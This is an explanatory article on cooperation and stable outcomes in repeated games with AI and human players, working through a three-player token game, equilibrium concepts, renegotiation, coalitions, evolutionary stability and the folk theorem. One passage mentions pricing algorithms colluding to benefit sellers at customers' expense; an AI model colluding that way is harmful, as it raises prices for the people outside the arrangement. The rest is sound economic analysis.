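# Cooperation and stable outcomes in repeated games with many AI and human players

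## What is a repeated game with many players, and who are the players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. A repeated game is its standard model of a lasting relationship, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again and each can take account of what happened before. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), list some applications in economics, including collusion between firms, the credibility of governments, informal insurance in poor countries and trade on platforms such as eBay. Researchers now also include AI systems as players in these models, sometimes alongside people and sometimes acting on their behalf.

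The stage game is the round that repeats. It consists of a list of players, the actions available to each, and an objective, or payoff function, for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions the players might choose. Players prefer outcomes with higher numbers. In the basic model, the stage game never changes, so a generous act in one round doesn't increase the payoffs available in the next. Only information carries over between rounds, and the theory depends on how players can use it.

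### Three players with one token each

In a small public goods game, three players each hold one token and decide, without seeing the others' decisions, whether to keep it or put it in a common pot. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner, while a contributed token is worth 1/2 to every player, including those who put nothing in. The players could be neighbourhoods paying for a city-wide project or programmers giving time to free software. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among AI agents, uses these payoffs.

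| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

If all three contribute, each gets 1.5. If all three keep, each gets 1. A lone keeper gets the highest payoff, 2, and a lone contributor gets the lowest, 0.5.

In every row of the table, keeping gives a player half a point more than contributing, because a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 1/2 whatever the other two do. Game theorists say that keeping strictly dominates contributing. A player who knows the payoffs and cares only about its own doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because contributing with probability p lowers its average payoff by p/2.

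For the group the sum comes out the other way, because each contributed token costs 1 and produces three halves. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the general form for N players. Player i starts with an endowment e, contributes c_i, and ends with

e − c_i + m(c_1 + … + c_N),

where m is the return to each player from one contributed token. The dilemma needs m to lie strictly between 1/N and 1. With m above 1, contributing would pay for itself and nobody would hesitate. With m below 1/N, the pot would destroy value and keeping would be the right choice for everyone. In the three-player game m = 1/2 sits between 1/3 and 1. Some authors describe the same game by a multiplier r on the whole pot, which the players then divide equally, so that m = r/N; here r is 1.5.

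A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_−i) for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i′, where u_i is player i's payoff and s_−i is the other players' strategies. When the token game is played once, keeping dominates, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all three players to keep, and each gets 1.

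Yet all three would prefer to have 1.5 each. A move to an outcome that every player prefers is called a Pareto improvement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Many economists use the term more loosely, for a change that helps someone and hurts nobody. Going from all-keep to all-contribute is a Pareto improvement in the strict sense. Going from all-keep to two contributors and one keeper isn't one in that sense, because the keeper rises to 2 while the two contributors stay at 1.

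### Playing it again

Repetition gives players many more options because they can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds. The record of past actions is called the history. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, possibly a random one, to every possible history, including those the player never expects to see. For example, "keep if anyone kept last round, otherwise contribute" is a strategy once it also specifies a first move.

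The number of possible strategies is enormous. One round of the token game can end in 8 ways, so ten rounds can produce 8 to the power of 10 histories, a little over a billion, and a full strategy specifies a move for each. Analysts often consider only a smaller set of strategies. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (2018) uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on what the player did in the last round and how many of the others cooperated. With three players, such a strategy consists of six probabilities and an opening move.

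All of this assumes that the players see what everyone did, which theorists call perfect monitoring. The assumption is strong, but it is a convenient place to start.

To compare strategies, a player also needs a way to compare streams of payoffs. Players usually do this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A point in the next round counts for δ points now, a point in the round after that for δ², and so on. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, note that δ can represent either patience, with values near 1 for players who care about the future almost as much as the present, or the probability that another round follows. If that probability is 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and no player ever knows that the current round is the last.

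The arithmetic is the same for both readings, but the second is often easier to defend for software because it doesn't require assuming that a program is impatient. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, tell their agents that there is an 80% chance of another round.

Adding up a discounted stream gives a number that grows with δ and is awkward to set beside the payoffs in the table. Theorists therefore multiply the sum by 1 − δ and work with the average discounted payoff,

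(1 − δ)(u_1 + δu_2 + δ²u_3 + …),

where u_t is the payoff in round t. The factor, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, explains, puts the repeated game and the stage game on the same scale. If all three players contribute for ever, each has an average of 1.5 whatever δ is.

A player who is the lone keeper once collects 2 in that round and then 1 in every later round, because nobody contributes any more. That stream averages 2(1 − δ) + δ, or 2 − δ. At δ = 0.8 the average is 1.2, which is less than 1.5. At δ = 0.2 it is 1.8, so a player that impatient would take the 2 and accept 1 in every later round.

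How badly can the others treat a player? The minmax payoff answers this. It is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who anticipates their actions and responds as well as possible:

minmax payoff of i = min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of u_i).

In the token game, the lowest payoff that the other two players can force on a player is 1. The worst they can do is contribute nothing, because they can't take a token away from its owner. The player then does best by keeping their own token too, which gives them a payoff of 1.

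In this game, the minmax payoff happens to equal the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium. In other games, the minmax payoff can depend on whether the opponent can randomise. Manea's example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A player who can anticipate the opponent's choice of heads or tails wins 1, but averages 0 if the opponent randomises evenly.

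In every equilibrium of the repeated game, each player gets at least its minmax payoff. Manea argues that a player in a Nash equilibrium knows the others' strategies, so in each round it could respond as well as possible to what they are about to do and get at least its minmax payoff. A strategy that brought it less would therefore not be its best reply. (The argument fails if the others can coordinate on private information that the player lacks.) So no equilibrium of the token game, however long it runs, can have one player as the only contributor in every round, with a payoff of 0.5.

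### Who counts as a player

Under these definitions, a player is anything that chooses among the actions, has some information and is assigned a payoff function. It may be a person, a firm or an LLM agent, which is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, perhaps on behalf of a user.

The boundaries between players are less obvious for AI systems than for people, and are partly a matter of design. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. The cars could pool all their data while each acts for its own occupant, or share one objective while keeping their data separate for privacy. A car might even serve different people over time, if it acts for whoever owns it at the moment. Engineers and companies make these choices for cars, whereas nobody makes them for people. Commercial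 reasons may weigh heavily, since buyers may prefer a car that puts its occupant first.

A player can also be much larger than any one agent. In *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026), the players are the companies whose models advise many clients at once. The paper's example from existing practice is online advertising, where advertisers set budgets and goals but leave the bidding to an intermediary. A single intermediary may bid for several advertisers competing for the same slot.

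The same payoff table can describe different games, depending on who the players are. Suppose that one company's model advises all three token holders, that they follow its advice, and that the company cares about their combined payoff. Each contributed token then takes 1 from that combined payoff and adds 1.5, so the company tells everyone to contribute and there is no dilemma. If the model advises only two of the three, each token they contribute takes 1 from their combined payoff and adds exactly 1, so the company has no reason to prefer either action.

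### Three senses of an AI system's objective

Economists usually model a human player with one payoff function. Modelling an AI agent takes more care because "its objective" can mean what someone has told it to pursue, what its behaviour suggests it is pursuing, or what the person it acts for wants.

The instructed objective is the easiest to find because it is often in the prompt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tell every agent that its objective is to maximise its own total points, because a game is a social dilemma only if the payoffs capture everything the players care about.

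An agent's revealed objective is the payoff function that would explain its behavior, and it may differ from the instruction. When the agents in *CoopEval* played the token game only once, the newer models nearly always kept their tokens, as the instruction implies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, contributed about one time in five.

Judging by the model's written reasoning, this is more likely a mistake than generosity, though such reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does. Tewolde and colleagues report cases across their games in which GPT-4o worked out that one action was dominant and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". An agent's behaviour may also fit no stable objective, in which case the revealed objective is just a convenience for the analyst.

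The user's objective can differ from both. A player who contributes a token loses half a point on balance and gives each of the other two players half a point. A user who values each of the others' points more than half as much as their own therefore prefers to contribute, whatever the others do, and faces no dilemma. But if that user tells an agent to maximise the user's own points, the agent will keep the token whenever it follows the instruction correctly.

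The company behind the model may also have its own aims. Shaki and colleagues think today's systems are arguably built mostly to give each user a useful answer, but they expect that providers may come to care about things such as their clients' combined performance, total resource use or their own market position.

Which of these belongs in the payoff function depends on the purpose of the analysis. To predict what agents will do, an analyst needs the objective that fits their behaviour, but judging whether the outcome is good requires knowing what the users want. If a prompt poorly states what its author cared about, a model of the game can predict the agents' behaviour correctly and still be little help in judging the outcome.

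### The question behind the models

One participant in an online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, asked whether there is any plausible model in which many AI systems, billions of people and millions of groups, all with different values, reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. The participant also asked whether someone could instead prove that no such equilibrium exists.

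An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. An equilibrium can last because no player gains by being the only one to depart from it. In the token game played once, the two requirements conflict, because the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep, but everyone would be better off if all contributed. Efficiency also does not ensure that everyone gains from cooperating. Two contributors and one keeper is an efficient outcome, because any change that helped the contributors would leave the keeper worse off, yet the contributors get no more than they would if all three kept.

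Cooperation can fail even when each AI system faithfully serves someone whose interests are close to everyone else's. In an example from Conitzer, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The lower choice determines the quality of the whole service. Both agents care mainly about that quality, but each also has a slight incentive to be the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111, but an agent that drops to 90 gets 112. The other then does better by dropping too, and the same reasoning applies at 90, at 80 and all the way down. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to choose 0, where each gets 11.

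## What counts as a stable outcome, and what counts as a cooperative one?

Conitzer's two agents end up at quality 0 because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. If the two agents could change their choices together, they would both choose 100 and get 111 each instead of 11. Whether an outcome is stable therefore depends on which players can deviate and how the other players act when that happens. Game theorists have a separate stability concept for almost every combination of these conditions.

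Three plans for the token game bring out the differences:

- **Permanent keeping.** Everyone keeps in every round, whatever has happened.
- **Grim trigger.** Everyone contributes until somebody keeps, and from then on everyone keeps for ever.
- **One-round penance.** Everyone contributes. A player who breaks the plan must contribute alone in the next round while the other two keep, and then all three return to contributing. A player who skips the penance owes it again. If several players break the plan together, the lowest-numbered of them does the penance for all.

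The table gives the verdict on each plan at δ = 0.8.

| Concept | Who may depart | What stays fixed | Permanent keeping | Grim trigger | One-round penance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfect equilibrium | One player, after any history | The others' strategies | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| ε-equilibrium | One player, for a gain above ε | The others' strategies | Passes | Passes | Passes |
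| Correlated equilibrium | One player, after a private signal | The signals and the others' responses | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weak renegotiation-proofness | All players, to another part of the same plan | The plan's own list of continuations | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Strong renegotiation-proofness | All players, to any plan that passes the weak test | The set of such plans | Fails | Fails | Passes |
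| Perfect coalitional equilibrium | Any group, for one round | Non-members' actions now, the plan later | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Evolutionary stability | A few newcomers with a different strategy | The rest of the population | Ties | Ties | Ties |

### One player at a time

A Nash equilibrium of a repeated game can rest on behaviour that nobody would carry out. Suppose the penance lasted for ever, so that a player who kept once had to contribute alone in every later round for a payoff of 0.5. This plan is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by keeping. Even a defector who ignores the penance averages only 1.2, against 1.5 for contributing. But no defector would carry out the penance when keeping brings 1. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows the plan.

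The one-shot deviation principle makes it manageable to check every history, even though ten rounds already have a billion of them. With discounting and bounded payoffs, a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by changing a single action and then going back to its strategy. If some longer departure raised a player's payoff, then one with a finite number of changes would too, because rounds far enough in the future hardly count. If the last of those changes doesn't raise the payoff by itself, the player can drop it at no loss and look at the change before, and repeating this eventually reaches a single change that does.

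For grim trigger, this leaves two situations to check. While everyone is contributing, keeping once lowers a player's average from 1.5 to 1.2. After a defection, contributing once brings 0.5 now and 1 in each later round, for an average of 0.9, compared with 1 for keeping. Neither deviation raises the player's average at δ = 0.8. The next section covers how patient the players have to be.

The penance plan also passes. A player who keeps out of turn gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, which is worth 0.8 today. A player who skips the penance also gains half a point and loses 0.8, because they have to do the penance again. Permanent keeping passes too, because a lone contributor loses half a point under the original payoff table and changes nothing in later rounds.

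In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. This concept matters most when everyone knows which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the standard argument for two players. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. By the same reasoning, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a ten-round token game is for players to keep their tokens in every round.

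Yet if all three play grim trigger for those ten rounds, one player can gain at most half a point by deviating, by keeping in round ten. That averages 0.05 per round, so grim trigger is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.05. The average somewhat understates the incentive to deviate, because a player who has reached round ten can gain half a point in that round, as much as in the one-shot game.

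In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions at random and privately sends each player only its own part. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. The driver who sees red expects the other to go, so prefers to stop. Signals don't help when the token game is played once, because keeping is better whatever the others do. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium with signals that carry no information, so all three plans pass this test.

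### When the players can talk after a defection

Grim trigger looks weaker once the players can communicate. After one of them has kept, the plan gives all three 1 per round forever. Any of them could propose overlooking the lapse and going back to 1.5, and the other two would gain by agreeing. But a player who expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, see an inconsistency in the usual account, which assumes that players believe cooperation can last but would give it up forever because someone cheated once.

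One of the two proposed tests is weak renegotiation-proofness. A subgame perfect equilibrium passes if none of its continuations gives every player more than another of its continuations does. Grim trigger has one continuation worth 1.5 to every player and another worth 1, so it fails. Permanent keeping has only one continuation, so it passes.

Endless repetition of a one-shot equilibrium passes that test too easily. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for every player than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that this stronger test allows comparisons with other equilibria, which can challenge the endless repetition. In the token game, the penance plan does this by giving every player 1.5 instead of 1.

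The penance plan survives because punishing doesn't hurt the players who do it. Farrell and Maskin use the same device in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3. A player who cheats must then cooperate for a while as the other defects. The injured player gets 3 instead of 2 during this punishment, and so has no reason to forgive early.

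In the token game, the two innocent players each get 1.5 during the penance, 1 from keeping their own token and 1/2 from the token the offender contributes. They would get the same by forgiving. No other arrangement would give both of them more, because a token contributed by either one takes 1 from the pair and returns exactly 1 to it. If a contributed token returned more than 1/2 to each player, the innocent players would lose by punishing this way, and the plan would need a different penance.

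Outside the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation can rule out much cooperation. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a market and want to split the monopoly profit. When the firms compete by choosing quantities, the arrangement passes the weak test only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the profit. When they compete on price, each needs almost a third. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, only the payoffs of the one-shot equilibrium pass.

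These results apply to two-player games and generally assume that the players are patient. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof for one set of sufficient conditions and repaired the proof using slightly stricter conditions.

### When any group can depart

With three or more players, a group can include more than one player but not all of them. Ali and Liu introduce their concept in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2026) with an example of three people who choose roommates every month. Each room holds two people. Each person gets a payoff of 3 for living with her favourite, 2 for living with the other person and 1 for living alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann.

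In a single month no arrangement is safe. If Ann and Bella share, then Bella and Carol both gain by sharing instead: Bella goes from 2 to 3 and Carol from 1 to 2. Repetition changes that. Let Ann and Bella share every month, on the understanding that if Bella leaves with Carol, then from the next month Ann and Carol will share and Bella will be alone. Bella's average from leaving is 3 once and 1 ever after, so she stays if

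(1 − δ)·3 + δ·1 ≤ 2,

which means δ ≥ 1/2. Carol would still like to go, but she can't do it without Bella.

Players must also be deterred from abandoning the punishment. While Ann and Carol share, Ann and Bella are both tempted to pair up, but if they did, Bella and Carol would share afterwards and Ann would be alone. While Bella and Carol share, Carol faces the same threat of ending up alone. In each arrangement, one member of the tempted pair would lose by leaving, which is enough to stop the pair from forming.

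The general definition follows the example. A plan specifies a default outcome after every history. A group C can profitably block the plan if it can bring about some other outcome a′ this round such that, for every member i,

(1 − δ)v_i(a′) + δU_i(continuation after the block) > U_i(following the plan).

Here v_i is the payoff in the round and U_i is the average discounted payoff. The plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no group of any size can profitably block it after any history.

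Grim trigger fails because, during the punishment, all three players can agree to contribute for one round and get 1.5 each instead of 1. They then return to keeping, as grim trigger requires, but their average payoff is still 1.1 rather than 1. Permanent keeping fails for the same reason. This departure is more modest than renegotiation, because the group ignores the plan for one round rather than replacing it.

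Ali and Liu find that cooperation among patient players usually doesn't become much harder to sustain when every group can break away. A group departs only if all its members gain, so the others need to deter just one of them. They punish only that member, the scapegoat, as if she had acted alone. Unless two players have payoff functions that are rescaled copies of each other, patient players can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than the individual minmax.

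The penance plan is a small scheme of this kind. Suppose that during player 1's penance all three agree to contribute instead. Players 2 and 3 each get 1.5 that round, the same as under the plan, but player 2 then owes a penance for breaking the plan, so player 2 refuses and the agreement collapses.

Scapegoating stops working when a group's interests coincide completely. In a game where two players each get 1 if both choose the first of two actions and 0 otherwise, always choosing the second action is a subgame perfect equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But the pair can switch together. If w is the lowest payoff in any perfect coalitional equilibrium, they can get 1 now and at least w later, so w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw, which means w must be at least 1. If one of the zero outcomes instead gives one player slightly more than 0 and the other slightly less, patient players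 can hold both payoffs close to 0 by threatening one player at a time.

This result concerns the limit of patience, so it doesn't establish how patient the players must be, and the required patience could grow as their interests converge. Ali and Liu concede that it may also look like a knife-edge result, but they reply that alignment matters in less special cases too, such as grim trigger. If players treat everyone alike after every history, a punishment hurts all of them equally, so they all want to abandon it. No plan with that symmetry passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma or the token game, however patient the players are.

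Side payments are another case, and it matters who can see them. Ali and Liu describe a firm that buys ten units a month from two suppliers that have no costs. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm. In a single month the firm keeps the whole $10, because it can play one supplier off against the other. With repetition at δ = 2/3, the firm can get $4 a month and each supplier $3. Now suppose the firm offers one supplier a private deal. If the deal leaves the firm with at least $4, the supplier gets at most $6 that month and nothing afterwards, because everyone reverts to the one-month outcome. Its average is then at most a third of $6, or $2, which is less than the $3 it would otherwise get, so it declines. If the deal leaves the firm with less than $4, the others ignore it and the firm is worse off.

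This works only if everyone can see who paid whom. If the payment is secret, the firm can pay the supplier the full 10 this month and take 10 in every later month. The supplier then averages 3.33 instead of 3 and the firm 6.67 instead of 4, so both gain by deviating and the arrangement is not stable. No other plan would fix this, because a group whose members can pay each other secretly behaves like a single player with its own minmax payoff. In this example, only the one-month outcome satisfies both pairs.

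Secret payments needn't be bad for everyone. If all three token holders could secretly pay one another, then by the same theorem their payoffs would have to total at least 4.5 after every history. They would have to keep contributing even while punishing someone, and punish with fines.

How much power to give a breakaway group is a modelling choice. Under the older concept of strong Nash equilibrium, a group can commit to a joint strategy for all future rounds. Ali and Liu let a group agree only on what to do in the current round, and they don't let some members break that agreement. A variant that lets them break it leads to the same set of payoffs as players become very patient. In 1989, Joseph Greenberg proposed an approach in which players deviate only if they gain under every continuation they consider possible. Ali and Liu show in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect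 Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) that the most permissive version of this approach leads to exactly the same paths of play as their own.

### When newcomers can enter

Evolutionary game theory models a population of strategies rather than players who reason about their choices. Groups form at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns strictly more than any newcomer strategy that is rare enough, and neutrally stable if it earns at least as much.

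No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, but infinitely many are neutrally stable. This is because different strategies can behave identically until something unusual happens. If everyone in a token-game population plays grim trigger, a newcomer who contributes unconditionally behaves just like the rest, and everyone gets 1.5. The newcomers have no advantage or disadvantage, so their share can drift upwards by chance.

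A new player who always keeps averages 1.2 against two grim-trigger players, 1.6 against one grim-trigger player and one unconditional contributor, and 2 against two unconditional contributors. If q is the share of unconditional contributors, the player's expected average is 1.2 + 0.8q, which exceeds 1.5 once q passes 3/8. Above that share, the strategy can enter the population, although it couldn't enter the original one. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) named the property of resisting such two-step entries.

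García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium can be invaded in two steps if individual and collective interests conflict and the repeated game is likely enough to continue. First, a neutral newcomer, which does as well as the existing players, drifts into the population. Its presence then gives a second newcomer an advantage.

Defection is no more stable than cooperation. When nobody contributes, players who never contribute look the same as players who would start contributing once somebody else did. If the second type becomes common, a newcomer who contributes in the first round gets 0.5 in that round and 1.5 in each later round, for an average of 1.3, compared with 1 when nobody contributes.

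So a population should move back and forth between cooperation and defection, and in simulations it does. García and van Veelen point out in their 2018 paper that short runs can miss these cycles. In a 1993 study, cooperation emerged among defectors, but most of the simulations ran for 200 generations, which was too short to show whether it would later collapse. A 1991 study that found cycles ran simulations for as many as 90,000 generations. García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

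Much of this depends on strategies earning exactly equal payoffs, and small penalties can break those ties. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) studies populations in which complex strategies carry a slight payoff penalty. Unconditional contributors then have a small advantage over grim-trigger players, who are penalized for a memory they never use. Players who always keep need no memory, so they are better protected against drift.

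### Three meanings of "cooperative"

A stable outcome need not be a good one. In the token game, patient players can sustain payoffs barely above 1, even when groups of players can deviate together.

Here, a cooperative outcome is one that every player prefers to the equilibrium of the stage game. People also call an outcome cooperative when it has the highest total payoff or divides the gains fairly. These three senses differ, but they are easy to confuse in the token game because having everyone contribute is cooperative in all of them.

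Suppose instead that a contributed token is worth 0.8 to player A, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to C, while a kept token is still worth 1 to its owner. Keeping still dominates, and if everyone keeps, each player gets 1.

| Who contributes | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, every round | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| A and B, every round | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| A every round, B two rounds in three | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

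The first arrangement has the highest total payoff, but C does worse than if nobody had contributed. This arrangement can't last without side payments, because C can always get 1 by keeping. Under the second, everyone gets more than 1. The third gives equal payoffs but a lower total. "Fair" is ambiguous here, because it could mean equal payoffs, as in the third arrangement, or equal contributions, as in the first.

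All three meanings of cooperation also depend on who is in the game. If every contributed token in the original game also reduced a bystander's payoff by 0.6, full contribution would raise the players' total by 1.5 and lower the bystander's payoff by 1.8. Farrell and Maskin's firms cooperate in the first sense when they share a monopoly profit, but their customers pay higher prices. Price collusion by algorithms, which a later section covers, also benefits sellers at their customers' expense.

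Players aren't guaranteed to benefit, either. In *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (2025), a preliminary paper, Miller and Watson model a group of insiders who negotiate the plan for everyone and steer the outsiders with rewards and punishments. The outsiders don't take part in the negotiation, so they can't claim a share of what it produces.

Ali and Liu's model of a labour market includes firms and workers as players. When everyone can see past wages, patient firms can hold wages down by agreeing not to poach one another's workers and threatening a salary war if any firm does. The same visibility lets workers bargain collectively for higher pay by turning down tempting offers from individual firms. Open wages help workers most when workers are plentiful, since competition would otherwise drive their pay towards zero, and help firms most when workers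 are scarce. If firms can keep wage terms private, both kinds of collusion become impossible.

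## When can patient players sustain cooperation?

Grim trigger keeps three token holders contributing at δ = 0.8 and fails at δ = 0.2. The threshold is the δ at which a player's gain from keeping once equals the discounted value of what that player loses afterwards.

### How patient the players must be

Suppose N identical players each have one token to keep or contribute, and each contributed token pays m to every player. A player considering keeping the token can reason in four steps.

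1. If everyone contributes, each player gets Nm per round.
2. Keeping while the other N − 1 contribute brings 1 + (N − 1)m, which is 1 − m more.
3. From the next round on, nobody contributes and everyone gets 1, so the player loses Nm − 1 in each later round.
4. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to (Nm − 1)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or (Nm − 1)δ/(1 − δ).

Contributing is at least as good as keeping if the gain is no larger than the losses:

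1 − m ≤ (Nm − 1)δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the δ terms gives 1 − m ≤ δ(N − 1)m, so

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((N − 1)m).

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing, and the denominator is what that player gets from everyone else's tokens. With three players and m = 1/2, the threshold is 0.5 divided by 1, or 1/2. If δ is the probability of another round, a game that lasts two rounds on average is long enough to sustain cooperation.

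Players need more patience when the pot is less productive. The threshold is 0.75 at m = 0.4 and about 0.93 at m = 0.35. It stays below 1 as long as Nm exceeds 1, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation at some level of patience in every dilemma of this kind.

No other plan can keep everyone contributing in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger, because grim trigger already holds a defector to the minmax payoff of 1. The gentler one-round penance also works from δ = 1/2 upwards, so in this game the players can forgive after one round without having to be more patient. At δ = 1/2, an offender who gets 0.5 for one round and 1.5 in every later round has a discounted average payoff of 1, the same as under permanent keeping.

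### The folk theorem

Similar threats can sustain many other outcomes. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they called it the folk theorem.

The theorem concerns payoff profiles, which list one average payoff per player. A profile is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes of the stage game, for example by taking turns or following a public lottery. It is individually rational if every player gets more than their minmax payoff. The version in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, is then:

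Each feasible and individually rational payoff profile has a threshold for δ that is below 1. At any δ above that threshold, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs.

With two players, this needs no further condition. With three or more, the players' interests must differ enough, which the next section explains.

The threshold depends on the profile. The table shows four plans for players A, B and C in the token game, with permanent keeping as the threat. The payoffs are simple averages over ten rounds.

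| Plan | A | B | C | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute in every round | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All contribute in one round out of ten | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.933 |
| B and C always contribute, A in one round out of ten | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.933 |
| Nobody ever contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any |

Under the third plan, B and C get more than 1 only in the tenth round. Either could then get 2 by keeping instead of 1.5 by contributing, but would give up an extra half point every ten rounds from then on. Contributing is worthwhile only if δ¹⁰ is at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.933.

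### Why the punishers punish

In the oldest version of the theorem, the other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff forever. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but punishing may also hurt the punishers, in which case the threat is not credible.

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) used a credible threat: after a deviation, everyone plays an equilibrium of the stage game forever. No player gains by departing alone from that equilibrium, so the plan is subgame perfect if players are patient enough. It can support any feasible profile that gives every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. Tewolde and colleagues rely on a result of this kind when they count repetition among the mechanisms that let self-interested agents cooperate.

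Friedman's threat is enough for the token game, because the one-shot equilibrium already gives everyone the minmax payoff. It would not be enough if each player had a third option, sabotage, which means keeping the token and giving up 1.5 points to lower each other player's payoff by half a point. Nobody would sabotage in a single round, so the one-shot equilibrium would still give everyone 1. But two saboteurs could hold the third player to 0, so the minmax payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Outcomes that give players between 0 and 1 would need sabotage as a threat, but a player who joins another in sabotage ends the round with −1, instead of the 0.5 they would get by keeping the token without sabotaging.

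One way to get players to carry out punishments is to punish anyone who refuses, then anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved that this works for players who don't discount the future. It can fail when players do discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 per round while the offender gets 0. Each punishment in the chain must then last longer than the one before, but each added round deters less because players give little weight to distant rounds.

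Their own construction rewards the punishers instead. Here is a plan of that type for the sabotage game:

- **Normal play.** Everyone contributes.
- **Punishment.** If one player deviates, the other two sabotage for one round while the offender keeps.
- **Reward.** From then on, a public lottery decides each round. With probability 3/4 everyone contributes, and with probability 1/4 only the offender does. The offender averages 1.25 and the punishers 1.5.

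Anyone who breaks the plan at any stage becomes the new offender, and punishment starts again. The table gives average payoffs at δ = 0.8.

| Situation | Following the plan | Best single departure |
|---|---|---|
| Any player in normal play | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Punisher during the sabotage | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Offender during the sabotage | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Offender contributing alone later | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Offender contributing with the others later | 1.3 | 1.2 |
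| Former punisher contributing later | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A player who deviates from normal play gains half a point, then scores 0 for one round and gets a quarter of a point less in every round after that. During the sabotage, the offender can do no better than to keep. Any other move loses points immediately and leads to another round of punishment.

The punishers have the hardest task because each gives up 1.5 points to sabotage. They do it because a player who refuses becomes the next offender and loses the quarter-point bonus in every later round. If all three players instead averaged 1.25 after the punishment, sabotaging would be worth 0.8 to a punisher and refusing 0.9, so they would refuse. Greater patience wouldn't change this, because refusing would save 1.5 points now and delay the return to 1.25 by only one round. With a permanent bonus, a sufficiently patient player will accept any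 one-time loss from punishing.

The threat of permanent keeping is enough to sustain full contribution, so the three phases are needed only for outcomes that Friedman's threat can't support. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin use a simpler scheme in which both players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a fixed time and then return to normal play. This scheme doesn't extend to every larger game, because there may be no set of actions that holds all players to their minmax payoffs at once.

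These plans require everyone to know who deviated. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can see and message only their neighbours in a network. After a deviation, these players need an extra phase to spread the offender's name. The folk theorem still holds if removing any one player leaves the others connected, and can fail otherwise. Four players in a ring meet this condition, but three in a line don't, because the two at the ends can learn about each other only through the one in the middle.

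### When the players know the last round

Cooperation in the token game breaks down when players know which round is last, because they can reason backward from that round to the first, however many rounds there are.

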